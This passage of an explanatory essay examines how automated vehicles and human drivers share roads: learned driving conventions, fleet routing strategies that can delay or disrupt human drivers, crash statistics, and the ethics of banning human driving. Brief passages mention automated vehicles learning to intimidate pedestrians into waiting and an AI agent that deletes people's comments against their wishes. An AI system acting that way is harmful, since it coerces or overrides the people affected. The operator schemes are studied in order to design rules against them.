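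In tests among recorded human traffic, the version trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenes, compared with 0.7 per cent for the version trained with 30 minutes of it. Thirty hours of recordings did no better than 30 minutes. Software trained with human data also left larger gaps, cut in less and yielded more at junctions. It took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene instead of 3.8, which suggests that much of the pushy driving learned through pure self-play comes from hurrying. People usually want to arrive on time but don't try to save every possible second.

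The recorded drivers couldn't react to the software, so the tests don't show how people would respond to such a car. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the software caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of cases.

If the method works on real roads, human conventions could survive even when few people are left to follow them, because machines that had learned the conventions would keep following them. A driver could then still rely on familiar habits at α = 0.9, where nine in ten of the driver's encounters are with machines.

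Developers need recordings of people driving, and these will change as traffic does. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the existing group has a stable convention. Today's recordings mostly show people dealing with other people, but recordings from a mostly automated road would show people who had already adapted to machines, perhaps by following too closely or pushing in. Software trained on them would learn those habits as if they were the human convention. Developers could keep using older recordings, but then their cars might preserve habits that people had given up for good reasons.

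The recordings also leave out conventions that depend on meeting the same person again. The scenes that Cornelisse and colleagues used last nine seconds, and the software never meets the same driver in a later scene. It can learn to yield at a junction but not to return an earlier favour, which Shirado and colleagues' turn-taking pairs did from one round to the next.

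## Do the remaining human drivers lose out?

A fleet operator can delay other drivers, even those who never encounter its cars. For example, sending a thousand cars over one bridge slows the trip for everyone else who uses it. In most simulations, human drivers lose a little time this way, but in some they save time once they are a minority. The more serious risk is that operators competing for customers could benefit from making the roads unpredictable for anyone who drives independently.

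### Route choice as a game

Each driver slows down the others on the same road, so route choice is a game with many players. Suppose 100 drivers can take either of two roads, and a trip takes 10 + 0.2n minutes on a road with n vehicles. If 60 take one road and 40 take the other, their trips last 22 and 18 minutes, so some people on the slower road will switch. This continues until each road has 50 vehicles and every trip takes 20 minutes. No driver can then save time by switching, a state transport researchers call a Wardrop equilibrium.

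If the roads differ, an equilibrium can waste time. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, simulated 1,000 drivers choosing between a short road with little capacity and a longer road with more. (CAVs are connected and autonomous vehicles.) The preprint, *Social impact of CAVs* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2024), gives the travel times in minutes when q vehicles use a road:

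short road: 5 · (1 + (q/500)²)

long road: 15 · (1 + (q/800)²)

If people cared only about time, about 755 would take the short road and every trip would last 16.4 minutes. The average trip would be shortest, at 14.8 minutes, if about 597 took the short road. But trips would then take 12.1 minutes on the short road and 18.8 on the long one, so people on the long road would switch and the saving would disappear.

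### What a fleet operator can do

An operator can hold traffic at that better split because it chooses its passengers' routes. It can also rotate which customers take the longer route. Jamróz and colleagues list other advantages, such as data from every car, better predictions of what people will do, and the ability to change plans overnight, while human drivers take many days to adjust.

Their simulation makes these advantages as large as possible. Each day, the operator knows exactly how many people will take each road before it assigns its own cars. But the operator's cars drive just as people do, so the simulation leaves out platoons and the increasing amount of road capacity lost to each human driver.

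### Five goals for a fleet

The simulated people learned from their own trips and had fixed tastes, so some preferred the long road even when it was slower. After 200 days, the researchers replaced a share of them with a fleet, then compared trips on days 301 to 400 with trips on days 101 to 200.

The operator minimised a weighted sum of two total travel times, one for its own cars and one for the human drivers. The last column of the table shows the weights as a social value orientation.

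| Goal | Weight on fleet's time | Weight on humans' time | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 0° |
| Social | 1 | 1 | 45° |
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 | 90° |
| Disruptive | 1 | −9 | −84° |
| Malicious | 0 | −1 | −90° |

Jamróz and colleagues suggest why an operator might choose each goal. Selfishness is the default, and the social goal is what a city would want. An altruistic fleet might carry goods that can arrive late. A malicious operator might want to drive people off some roads to control those roads later, and a disruptive one would do the same while limiting the delay to its own cars. That limit is loose, though, since under these weights the operator can delay its own cars by up to nine minutes for every minute it delays human drivers.

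Altruistic fleets shortened human trips but lengthened their own, by a very large amount as the fleet grew. Social fleets did much the same, except that both groups saved time when the fleet made up a very large share of traffic. Malicious and disruptive fleets behaved like selfish ones while they were small. When they were large, traffic could swing back and forth between the roads, making everyone's trips longer.

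The selfish fleet is the most realistic case, and its effect on people changed direction as it grew. According to the model's formulas, people's tastes lead about 660 of the 1,000 drivers to take the short road, where a trip takes about 14 minutes, versus nearly 18 on the long road. A selfish fleet of 100 cars uses only the short road, which cuts its average trip from about 15.1 minutes to 14.2 and lengthens the average human trip by about a quarter of a minute.

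The operator of a large fleet moves some of its cars to the long road, because each car it adds to the short road delays hundreds of its own. This leaves more room on the short road for human drivers, who don't have to take turns on the long one. Both groups had shorter trips than before, and human drivers gained more. The effect on human drivers changed from a loss to a gain at a fleet share of about 25 per cent.

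In this model, a selfish fleet harms human drivers while they are a large majority but helps them once they are a minority. This counts against the simple view that machines harm people once machines are the majority.

In light traffic, human drivers lost time, and they lost more as the fleet grew, but in very heavy traffic the fleet made little difference to anyone. The more people's tastes led them away from the fastest route, the more a small selfish fleet could gain.

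### On real street networks

Simulations of real towns also show small losses for human drivers. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in the small Hungarian town of Csömör and replaced 377 of them with automated vehicles that learned their routes. When each vehicle minimised its own travel time, the automated vehicles' trips took 4.57 per cent less time and human trips took 0.70 per cent more, or just over a second on a three-minute trip. Malicious vehicles lengthened human trips by 5.43 per cent and their own by 36.29 per cent, so an operator would need a strong motive to use them.

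*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) used the street networks of Ingolstadt in Germany and Provins in France. In Ingolstadt, with 40 per cent of vehicles automated, human trips became 1.7 per cent longer, or about 20 seconds on a 20-minute trip, while automated trips became 3.7 per cent shorter.

In both Ingolstadt and Provins, human drivers lost time at every share of automated cars tested, without the reversal seen on the two-road network. The most likely reason is that each vehicle in these simulations minimised only its own travel time. A car that ignores the delay it causes other automated cars won't leave a crowded road to spare them, however many of them there are. If so, human drivers may do better with one large operator that coordinates its cars than with the same number of cars that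 each take their own fastest route. However, the simulated human drivers couldn't change their habits after the automated cars arrived, which may also have increased their losses.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one research group, at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, and its simulations share many assumptions. No one has measured these losses on a real road.

### Vehicles that learn their routes by trial and error

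While automated vehicles are still learning, they can also slow people down. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 drivers on two crossing roads, where vehicles on the shorter road have to give way to those on the longer one. In one equilibrium, everyone takes the short road and the average trip takes 53 seconds. In the other, everyone takes the long road and the average is 66 seconds, but no driver gains by switching to the short road, because they would have to wait for all the others to pass.

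The researchers started with everyone on the short road and replaced ten drivers with vehicles that used reinforcement learning. A single learning vehicle had quickly found the best road. With ten, each had to learn about traffic that the other nine kept changing. Five of the seven algorithms still hadn't settled on the short road after about 8,000 simulated days, or 22 years of commuting. Under those five, trips averaged 67 to 72 seconds across all vehicles. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learners.

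When people could change roads as well, traffic under the two successful algorithms drifted away from the better equilibrium. Human drivers' trips averaged 74 and 78 seconds, compared with about 65 for the automated vehicles.

This is more a warning about training vehicles on public roads than a forecast. An operator that controlled all ten vehicles could compare the two roads directly instead of letting each car experiment. Psarou (2026) reports in *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that learning vehicles also failed to settle on the best routes in Ingolstadt. In the later Ingolstadt simulations, they learned to save time after 10,000 simulated days of training. Operators could do that training on a computer, but Psarou and colleagues argue that current traffic simulators aren't realistic enough to replace learning on real streets.

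### When more automation makes trips longer

Extra road capacity doesn't guarantee shorter trips. Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, studied networks where people and machines each take their own fastest route. They proved that replacing human drivers can't increase total delay if everyone travels between the same two places and automation raises capacity by the same proportion on every road. If either condition fails, total delay can rise.

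The reason resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's trip longer. Suppose 100 drivers can take either of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 25 minutes and a narrow road that takes 0.2n minutes when n drivers use it. The wide road comes first on one route and second on the other. With 50 drivers on each route, a trip takes 25 + 10 = 35 minutes. A shortcut joins the two narrow roads, but it has so little capacity that hardly anyone can use it.

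Now suppose automation increases the shortcut's capacity so much that crossing it takes almost no time, and nothing else changes. Each driver saves time by taking both narrow roads, so eventually all 100 do, and the trip takes 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Anyone who went back to a wide road would need 45. In this example, human drivers and passengers lose the same five minutes, so the minority isn't harmed more than anyone else.

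### Winning customers by making the roads unpredictable

Fleet operators may care more about how many customers they have than about travel times. When Jamróz and colleagues let people switch between driving and joining the fleet, malicious and disruptive fleets could end up with a larger share of the traffic. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) explains how an operator could attract even people who dislike automated cars.

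The two identical roads again carry 100 vehicles, and trips take 10 + 0.2n minutes. Suppose 80 people are keen on automated cars, and a minute in one feels to them like 0.7 minutes of driving. The other 20 are sceptical, and to them it feels like 1.3 minutes. If the operator splits its cars evenly, everyone's trip takes 20 minutes. To the sceptics, 20 minutes in an automated car feels like 26 minutes of driving, so they would rather drive.

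Now suppose the operator tosses a coin each morning to decide which road gets 80 cars and which gets 20. Trips take 26 minutes on the crowded road and 14 on the clear one. The operator always gives the clear road to the sceptics and the crowded one to the keen customers. Someone who drives alone can't know which road is clear, so their trip is equally likely to take 14 or 26 minutes, an average of 20.

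| How long the trip feels | In the fleet, even split | In the fleet, random 80/20 split | Driving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 keenest people | 14 min | 18.2 min | 20 min |
| 20 most sceptical people | 26 min | 18.2 min | 20 min |

With the random split, everybody prefers the fleet and the operator has the whole market, but the average trip has risen from 20 minutes to 23.6. This takes six extra minutes a day from the keen customers, who stay because driving alone would feel even worse.

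A lone driver's average trip is no longer than before, but it is much harder to plan because it takes 14 minutes on half of all days and 26 on the other half. Jamróz and colleagues assume that arriving a minute late is twice as bad as arriving a minute early. A driver who allows 14 minutes will be 12 minutes late on half of all days, which is as bad as losing 12 minutes a day on average. Allowing 26 minutes means arriving 12 minutes early on half of all days, which is only as bad as losing 6 minutes a day. The driver therefore allows 26 minutes every day, so the trip in effect takes 26 minutes instead of 20. The researchers assume that fleet passengers avoid this problem because the operator knows the day's plan and picks them up at the right time.

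The operator could build up to this in stages. First, it signs up the 80 keen people and splits its cars evenly between the two roads. Then it sends all 80 down one road, chosen at random, while the 20 sceptics divide between the two. Trips take 28 minutes on the crowded road and 12 on the clear one. The keen customers still have no reason to leave, since 28 minutes in the fleet feels like 19.6 to them. Finally, the operator offers the sceptics a place on whichever road is clear.

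### How far this depends on the assumptions

The scheme works best with a single operator. Suppose two operators have 50 customers each, and each tosses its own coin to decide which road gets 40 of its cars and which gets 10. On half of all days they send their 40 cars down opposite roads, so the traffic evens out and every trip takes 20 minutes. Across all days, the sceptics' average trip is then 17 minutes, which feels like 22.1 minutes to them, so they go back to driving.

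But competition doesn't remove the temptation. Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026), in *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, simulated two operators competing for 200 drivers over 300 days. Random routing clearly won more customers with one operator, and the results were mixed with two. Even then, an operator that kept to an even split lost customers to a rival that randomised, so it was under pressure to do the same. The random strategies also won more customers when operators promised travel times they couldn't deliver.

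Another assumption is that the same people travel every day. But some would take a train or stay at home if trips became longer or less predictable, which would ease congestion and reduce the operator's income. Fleets can also add traffic. If robotaxis made 20 empty trips on top of the 100 others, trips would take 22 minutes instead of 20 with an even split, whatever the operator's goal.

In the December 2025 model, people can also switch effortlessly between driving and using the fleet. If they had to buy a different car or subscribe for six months, sceptics would join more slowly, but keen customers would also find it harder to leave when their trips got worse.

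A less obvious assumption is that anyone who wants an automated car has to accept the operator's route. If keen customers could ride in one and choose their own road, their average trip would take 20 minutes and feel like 14, while a trip with the fleet feels like 18.2. They would have good reason to leave the fleet, and without them the operator couldn't crowd one of the roads.

The weakest assumption is that drivers have no live traffic information, since many already use apps that show congestion. If a lone driver could see which road was clear, the trip would take about 14 minutes, which is faster than the fleet offers either group. People would leave the fleet until the clear road filled up. But an app can't show a jam before it forms, so those who set off early would still have to guess. The scheme is therefore more plausible where many people leave at about the same time and have to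 commit to a route early, for example at a river crossing.

### Rules for fleets

The most direct rule would require operators to publish each morning how many cars they plan to send down each road. Lone drivers could then choose the clear one, and the random split would lose its purpose. A total for each road wouldn't identify any passenger's trip, though operators might object that it reveals commercial information.

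A city could also change what operators earn. Jamróz and colleagues consider a market in which operators receive public money in proportion to their number of customers. They propose paying partly for low average travel time across all traffic:

payment = (1 − μ) · market share + μ · (best possible average time / actual average time)

In the simulation, random routing stopped being worthwhile once μ reached about 0.5. In the two-road example, an even split earns the operator 0.8(1 − μ) + μ, because only the 80 keen people join. The random split earns (1 − μ) + 0.85μ, because everyone joins but the average trip takes 23.6 minutes instead of 20. The even split therefore earns more once μ is above about 0.57. Where operators are funded by fares instead of public money, a city could build the same incentive into their permit fees.

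For ordinary selfish routing, a city could require the software to count some of the delay each car causes others. Psarou and colleagues tried this in Ingolstadt by giving that delay a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the car's own travel time. The increase in human drivers' travel time fell from 1.7 to 1.1 per cent, and the automated vehicles kept their time savings. Raising the weight to 0.2 reduced the increase by only another 0.1 percentage points and made automated trips 1.3 points longer, so a stricter rule may harm passengers far more than it helps drivers.

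Such a rule should cover every operator, because few passengers would choose a car that takes into account the delay it causes others if they could have one that doesn't. When only the tenth of automated vehicles with the most influence on traffic took this delay into account, their own trips became 0.2 per cent longer, while the selfish automated vehicles saved 4.2 per cent.

Cities could also make operators train their routing software away from public roads and limit how many vehicles experiment at once. To enforce any of these rules, they would need records of where the cars go. In the two-road example, cheating would be easy to spot. If an operator assigned 100 cars to the roads independently at random, more than 65 would end up on the same road less than once a year, whereas the coin-toss scheme puts 80 on one road every day. In a city with thousands of possible routes, an inspector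 would have much more trouble telling a deliberate jam from one that happened by chance.

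## Should people be made to leave?

If a government banned human driving, it would no longer need rules to protect human drivers from fleets. Some philosophers think governments should eventually do this, mainly for safety. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, a 2017 paper that Monash University (2018) submitted to Australia's National Transport Commission, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers. They also argue that human driving should be illegal once driverless cars are safer for third parties. In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll (2020) likewise conclude that human-driven cars should then leave regular traffic.

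The argument has three premises:

1. Automated vehicles endanger other people less than human drivers do.
2. People may not impose a risk on others that they could easily avoid.
3. The gain in safety is worth what the excluded drivers lose.

### Are automated vehicles safer?

The newest independent comparison of crash rates is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that American car insurers fund. Insurers benefit from fewer crashes but have no obvious reason to favour Waymo. However, the researchers relied on Waymo for its mileage data, and Waymo's website quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

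Robotaxi companies have to report even a scratch, while many minor crashes between human drivers never reach the police. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the descriptions of robotaxi crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged met that standard. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these, including 64 with no human at the wheel.

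Waymo's cars had 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rate for human drivers in the same places as 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent. If the researchers had wrongly left out another 64 Waymo crashes, its rate would still have been 37 per cent lower.

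The result varied between cities. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure probably rests on very few crashes, since Waymo opened its service there to the public only in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the driverless cars didn't use freeways during the study and often drove empty, so fewer people could be hurt.

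The argument for a ban depends mostly on harm to people outside the car. The most detailed figures on that harm come from Waymo itself. They cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes with injuries | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 |
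| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear, between vehicles | 169 | 88 |

Overall, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. The company raised the human figure to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) puts the reduction over Waymo's first 56.7 million miles at 79 per cent. Waymo has done most of its driving since then, so making the cars more assertive in 2025 doesn't seem to have caused many more injuries.

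There is too little data to compare deaths. In 2014, 32,675 people died on American roads over about 3 trillion miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered.

One could also object that human drivers in new cars, with automatic braking and other aids, are safer than the average driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims for both groups. Waymo's injury claims were 92 per cent lower than those for all human drivers and 90 per cent lower than those for drivers of the latest cars, so driver aids narrow the gap very little.

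The first premise is therefore well supported for Waymo's cars on city streets, but it doesn't follow that automated vehicles in general are safe. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that researchers can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage. The open-source system that Liu and colleagues tested crashed far more often than human drivers do. A government that banned human driving would have to decide which machines were good enough to replace human drivers.

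A machine can also be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers because, as Sparrow and Howard point out, a small number of young or reckless people cause most fatal crashes. Suppose that nine drivers each cause 1 crash and a tenth causes 91. Replacing all ten with machines that cause 5 crashes each cuts the total from 100 to 50, but the cars of the nine careful drivers now crash five times as often. Replacing only the tenth driver cuts the total to 14. It's hard to identify that driver in advance, but until machines are safer than careful drivers too, a government might do better to take away more licences instead of banning everyone from driving. Sparrow and Howard expect machines to overtake even the best drivers soon after they overtake the average.

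### Is driving an avoidable risk to others?

Sparrow and Howard compare a person who drives when a safer machine is available to a drunk driver. They argue that people may risk their own lives but have much less right to risk the lives of others. They add that the public supports laws against drunk driving because nobody needs to be drunk to get somewhere, and that soon nobody will need to drive either. Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, make the same comparison and add that the usual reasons for compulsory vaccination also support compulsory automated driving.

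Sober driving is closer to drunk driving when the risks are compared as ratios than as amounts. On the IIHS figures, human drivers crash 3.2 times as often as Waymo's cars. Suppose drunk drivers crash four times as often as other human drivers. The ratios are similar, but a person who drives sober instead of riding in a Waymo adds 2.8 crashes per million miles (4.06 − 1.28), while a person who drives drunk instead of sober adds about 12 (16.24 − 4.06). Even if the Waymo never crashed, the sober driver would add only 4.06. If how wrong it is to drive depends on how much danger the driver adds, sober driving won't become as bad as drunk driving, however good the machines get.

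Libertarian critics of a ban on human driving argue that the state may forbid only what violates other people's rights, and that a small avoidable risk doesn't. Jogging outside instead of on a treadmill slightly endangers other people on the pavement, but nobody thinks it wrongs them. They see driving for fun the same way. Driving for fun instead of watching television adds the whole risk of driving, 4.06 crashes per million miles, whereas driving to work instead of taking a robotaxi adds only 2.8. The critics conclude that if driving for fun doesn't violate anyone's rights, driving to work can't either.

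Müller and Gogoll reject the idea that the risk from traffic is too small to matter. They think people don't accept such risks without some compensation. Where nearly everyone drives, each driver arguably accepts the danger from others in return for being allowed to drive. When nine in ten people are passengers, most people bear the danger from drivers without imposing the same danger in return. This is a reason to object more to each driver as the minority who drive shrinks, even though the total danger is falling. But passengers may still want the option of driving one day, and that could be enough compensation.

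The objection to imposed risks also applies to the machines. According to *Dominating Risk Impositions*, companies and state officials decide where to test driverless cars, and no law requires them to consult the residents the cars might hit. If it's wrong to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, making the machine safer reduces the wrong but doesn't remove it.

### Would the losses be proportionate?

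At the 2014 American road death rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has about a one in 7,700 chance each year of being in a fatal crash. If machines would prevent 80 per cent of those deaths, banning about 9,600 people from driving would save one life a year. Some of the people saved would be the drivers themselves, who may have accepted the risk.

Whether the ban is proportionate depends on what the 9,600 people lose. If each would accept $100 a year to give up driving, the ban costs about $1 million for each life saved, which most governments would consider cheap. If each would want $5,000, it costs $48 million per life, which few governments would pay. A commuter who would rather read on the way to work loses nothing by switching if the ride is affordable, but someone with an old car, no savings and no robotaxi service nearby could lose their job.

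The number of drivers a ban has to stop to save one life doesn't fall as the human minority shrinks. But the benefit to traffic flow from removing each driver grows, because the last drivers to leave free the most road space. An operator that wants that space could therefore present a ban as a safety measure even though the safety argument is no stronger than before.

Some people would lose more than convenience if they had to stop driving. Mind Matters (2020) describes *Why We Drive*, in which the philosopher and mechanic Matthew Crawford defends driving against handing control to algorithms. But people who can't drive now could benefit from automated cars. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that total miles travelled could rise by up to 14 per cent once these cars are available to older people, people with disabilities and people without a licence.

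The vaccination analogy is weakest on proportionality, because a vaccine takes a few minutes and often costs the patient nothing, while a new car costs many people years of savings. Bhargava and Berkey would avoid some of this hardship by banning only the making, sale and purchase of new human-driven cars.

A government could also make human driving safer before considering a ban. Philosophers who write about mixed traffic have suggested that once a safer alternative exists, people who keep driving should take extra precautions, such as using a speed limiter or a lock that stops a drunk person from starting the car. In the United States, 10,497 people died in crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers in 2016, or 28 per cent of road deaths. A speed limiter only stops drivers from doing something they have no right to do. If such devices halved the human crash rate to 2.03 per million miles,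 a ban would prevent a further 0.75 crashes per million miles, instead of 2.8.

### Being pushed out without a ban

People could also stop driving because it becomes too expensive, slow or difficult, even if no one decides that they should stop. There is much less evidence about these pressures than about crashes.

Sparrow and Howard expect automated cars to be cheaper to insure, and the low rate of claims against Waymo supports this. That doesn't by itself make insurance more expensive for human drivers, whose premiums might even fall if the cars around them avoid more crashes. But their premiums could rise if careful drivers are the first to switch. Suppose an insurer covers 90 careful drivers who cost it $500 a year each and 10 reckless ones who cost $3,000 each. It has to charge an average of $750 to cover those costs. If 80 of the careful drivers move to automated cars, the average for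 the remaining 20 rises to $1,750. The insurer could still charge careful drivers $500 if it could identify them, but it would probably have to monitor how they drive. There is no evidence yet that people are being priced out.

Reserved lanes can also push people out. If one lane in three is reserved for automated vehicles when they make up a tenth of traffic, the other nine tenths have to fit into two lanes, each carrying 35 per cent more traffic than before. In Kraicer and colleagues' simulations, though, human drivers lost time only once automated vehicles were common.

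Road design could exclude people more completely. Sparrow and Howard predict that once nobody drives, cities could remove traffic lights and signs, and cars could bid electronically for the right to cross a junction. A human driver couldn't take part in an auction that lasts a fraction of a second. If a city removed the lights while a few people were still driving, it would in effect ban them, even though officials might describe the change as maintenance. Road redesign is still mostly a forecast. Kmoniček and Ruška, in *Changes in Traffic Infrastructure with the Arrival of Autonomous Vehicles*, expect cities to need less parking and to turn some existing spaces into waiting areas. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) argue that the public should take part in transport planning so that it doesn't serve only a few groups.

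Drivers may also lose skill. Someone who drives on one trip in ten needs ten years to get the practice that a daily driver gets in one. Such drivers would probably crash more often, and a government could then cite their crash rate to justify a ban, even though the machines had caused part of the problem. Nobody has followed drivers for long enough to measure this.

*Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, August 2026) reports that the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union blames Waymo for lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits between rides since Waymo's service began there in June 2025. The union acknowledges that it hasn't collected hard data. It relies on complaints from drivers, who share screenshots of their earnings in a group chat. Pay could also have fallen because more people were driving or because Uber and Lyft changed their rates. A better test would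 compare the change in Atlanta drivers' earnings after June 2025 with the change over the same period in similar cities that have no robotaxis.

Waymo argues that its cars make the roads safer, but that doesn't address a complaint about pay. Uber, Waymo's partner in Atlanta, can send a passenger either a robotaxi or a human driver through its app, so it can keep the customer even when a driver loses the fare.

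The union wants to keep robotaxis from picking up passengers at Atlanta's airport. It also proposes a fee of 50 cents to a dollar per robotaxi ride to retrain drivers. Landymore writes that Waymo's Atlanta service has covered more than 5.4 million miles. If a ride averages 6 miles, that is about 900,000 rides, and the fee would have raised between $450,000 and $900,000. At $5,000 per person, that would be enough to retrain 90 to 180 drivers. The fund would grow with the number of robotaxis, but many drivers might need help before it was large enough.

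### Who would keep driving?

Human driving is likely to last for decades even without a law to protect it. The average American car was 11.4 years old in 2014. If cars' ages are spread evenly, each car lasts about 23 years. So even if every new car from tomorrow drove itself, human-driven cars would remain the majority for about 11 years, and the last would disappear after about 23. But robotaxis cover more miles than private cars, so people could become a minority on busy streets much sooner.

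Rural areas may take longer still. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. No company has much reason to map a mile of farm track that may carry one paying passenger a day, when a mile of city street may carry thousands.

Emergency crews also need people who can drive, because they sometimes have to break ordinary traffic rules, cross a field or follow an officer's improvised signals. Floods are a particular problem, since Waymo's cars in Atlanta have repeatedly driven into flooded roads. A city that keeps human drivers only for emergencies would have to give them regular practice, because a crew that drives twice a year won't drive well.

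Driving enthusiasts have already organised. According to UnHerd (2019), the rally driver Alex Roy founded the Human Driving Association in 2018 after reading a manifesto that proposed filling dense cities with automated fleets. Sparrow and Howard think people's attachment to their cars will stop governments from banning all human driving at once, however strong the safety argument is.

### Pedestrians and cyclists remain

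Even if human driving were banned completely, people would still walk, cycle and step out of automated cars onto the pavement. The argument for a ban doesn't apply to them, because a pedestrian poses little danger to anyone in a car. Judging by Waymo's figures, they would be among those who benefit most.

Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that removing human drivers would make it easier for pedestrians to hold up traffic. Researchers at the University of Sydney warn both of this and of automated vehicles learning to intimidate people into waiting. They think that if nobody deals with these problems, cities might exclude the vehicles from places with many pedestrians.

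The Sydney researchers suggest basing priority partly on the number of people affected. An automated van carrying parcels would wait for a pedestrian, but a pedestrian might wait for a full driverless bus.

### Four policies

| Policy | Who gains most | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Quick transition | People whom human drivers would have hurt, people who can't drive, fleet operators | Paid drivers, enthusiasts, people who can't afford to switch |
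| Cap on the automated share | Paid drivers, people who want to keep driving | People hurt in crashes that machines would have avoided, people waiting for a ride |
| Separate spaces | Passengers on roads reserved for machines, drivers who live near roads left to people | Drivers who need to reach a closed area |
| Guaranteed access | Drivers who can't or won't switch | People hurt by the remaining drivers, taxpayers who maintain signs and lights for a few |

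For a quick transition, Sparrow and Howard propose a date after which nobody may make a car that a person can drive. They also suggest forbidding people from driving any car that can drive itself. People could still drive older, less safe cars, so enthusiasts would have a reason to keep them. Sparrow and Howard also want governments to support shared automated vehicles, including minibuses to and from railway stations. Without something like this, a quick transition would leave people who can't afford a new car with no way to travel.

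A cap on the automated share of driving would protect drivers' jobs, but it could lead to many avoidable crashes. Suppose people and machines drive 10 billion miles a year in a large city. If a cap holds the automated share at 50 per cent when it would otherwise reach 90, people drive an extra 4 billion miles. At the IIHS crash rates, that means about 11,000 more crashes a year serious enough to report to the police. A temporary cap that rises on a published schedule would lead to fewer additional crashes and still give paid drivers time to find other work.

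Supporters of separate spaces disagree about who should move. Robophilosophy's *The Future of Autonomous Driving* argues for keeping automated cars out of cities, because city driving requires communication with people. *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?* defends a right to drive but limits it to non-public roads because of the harm drivers do to others. A private track would satisfy some enthusiasts, but it wouldn't help people who drive to work.

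A guarantee of access could mean a right to drive or a right to get where one needs to go. CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020) reports a former German judge's view that the constitution might protect human driving, perhaps even from private companies, though the law on this is undeveloped. A right to drive would preserve what Crawford values but leave other people exposed to the danger. A right to get around would help more people, including those who have never been able to drive, and a city could meet it with cheap automated rides.

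The second kind of guarantee could also determine when a ban is acceptable. A government could close a district to human drivers only once automated vehicles had a better safety record on similar roads and everyone who needed to travel there could get an affordable ride at any hour. On current evidence, parts of Phoenix might meet the first condition. A village without robotaxis would meet neither, so its residents could keep driving there, but they would need a ride for the last part of a trip into a closed district.

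## Do findings about cars apply to software agents?

Findings about cars apply best where software agents and people compete for something scarce, such as appointments or computing time. Findings that depend on fear of a crash, or on people being able to see what the machines do, apply less well. Hardly anyone has tested directly whether the findings carry over, so the case for applying them rests mostly on how similar the two settings are.

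*Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) uses research on automated vehicles to sort the ways people and AI agents deal with each other into six kinds of relationship.

| Relationship | Example of what the agent does |
|---|---|
| Passive | Monitors email in the background and filters notifications |
| Deterministic | Runs a fixed task, such as regular backups |
| Assistive | Summarises meetings or organises files |
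| Cooperative | Analyses data while a human expert guides it |
| Competitive | Does coding work that junior developers would otherwise do |
| Confrontational | Deletes online comments against the wishes of the people who wrote them |

One agent can have several of these relationships at once. An automated car, for example, assists its passenger while competing with a taxi driver for work. Calling an agent cooperative therefore makes little sense without saying with whom. Lorente and colleagues leave open whose goals to count and how much weight to give each, and deciding this is the hard part of the slip-road problem.

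The paper also says that designers have made automated cars defensive because the software can't fully grasp complicated human situations. It suggests that the comparison could help designers decide how AI agents should behave. But Waymo made its cars more assertive in 2025 because it thought passive ones disrupted traffic, so the example of cars doesn't simply favour caution. The paper contains no experiment, and it leaves to future work how common each relationship is and how people experience it.

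### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Two patients can't have the same appointment, just as two cars can't occupy the same stretch of road, so the problem with adding up delays carries over to software. A booking system that minimised total waiting time could keep putting one person behind a large block of agents. The problem mostly disappears when agents read a web page, since a thousand of them can read it without using it up.

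People can copy a car's following distance because they can see it. They can't see most of what a software agent does, so they are less likely to pick up its habits, except visible ones such as how it words messages. A traffic finding about pedestrians is more relevant to agents. Pedestrians who can't tell which cars are automated may not exploit the automated ones until almost all cars are automated. People who can't tell whether a person or an agent is answering their emails are in a similar position.

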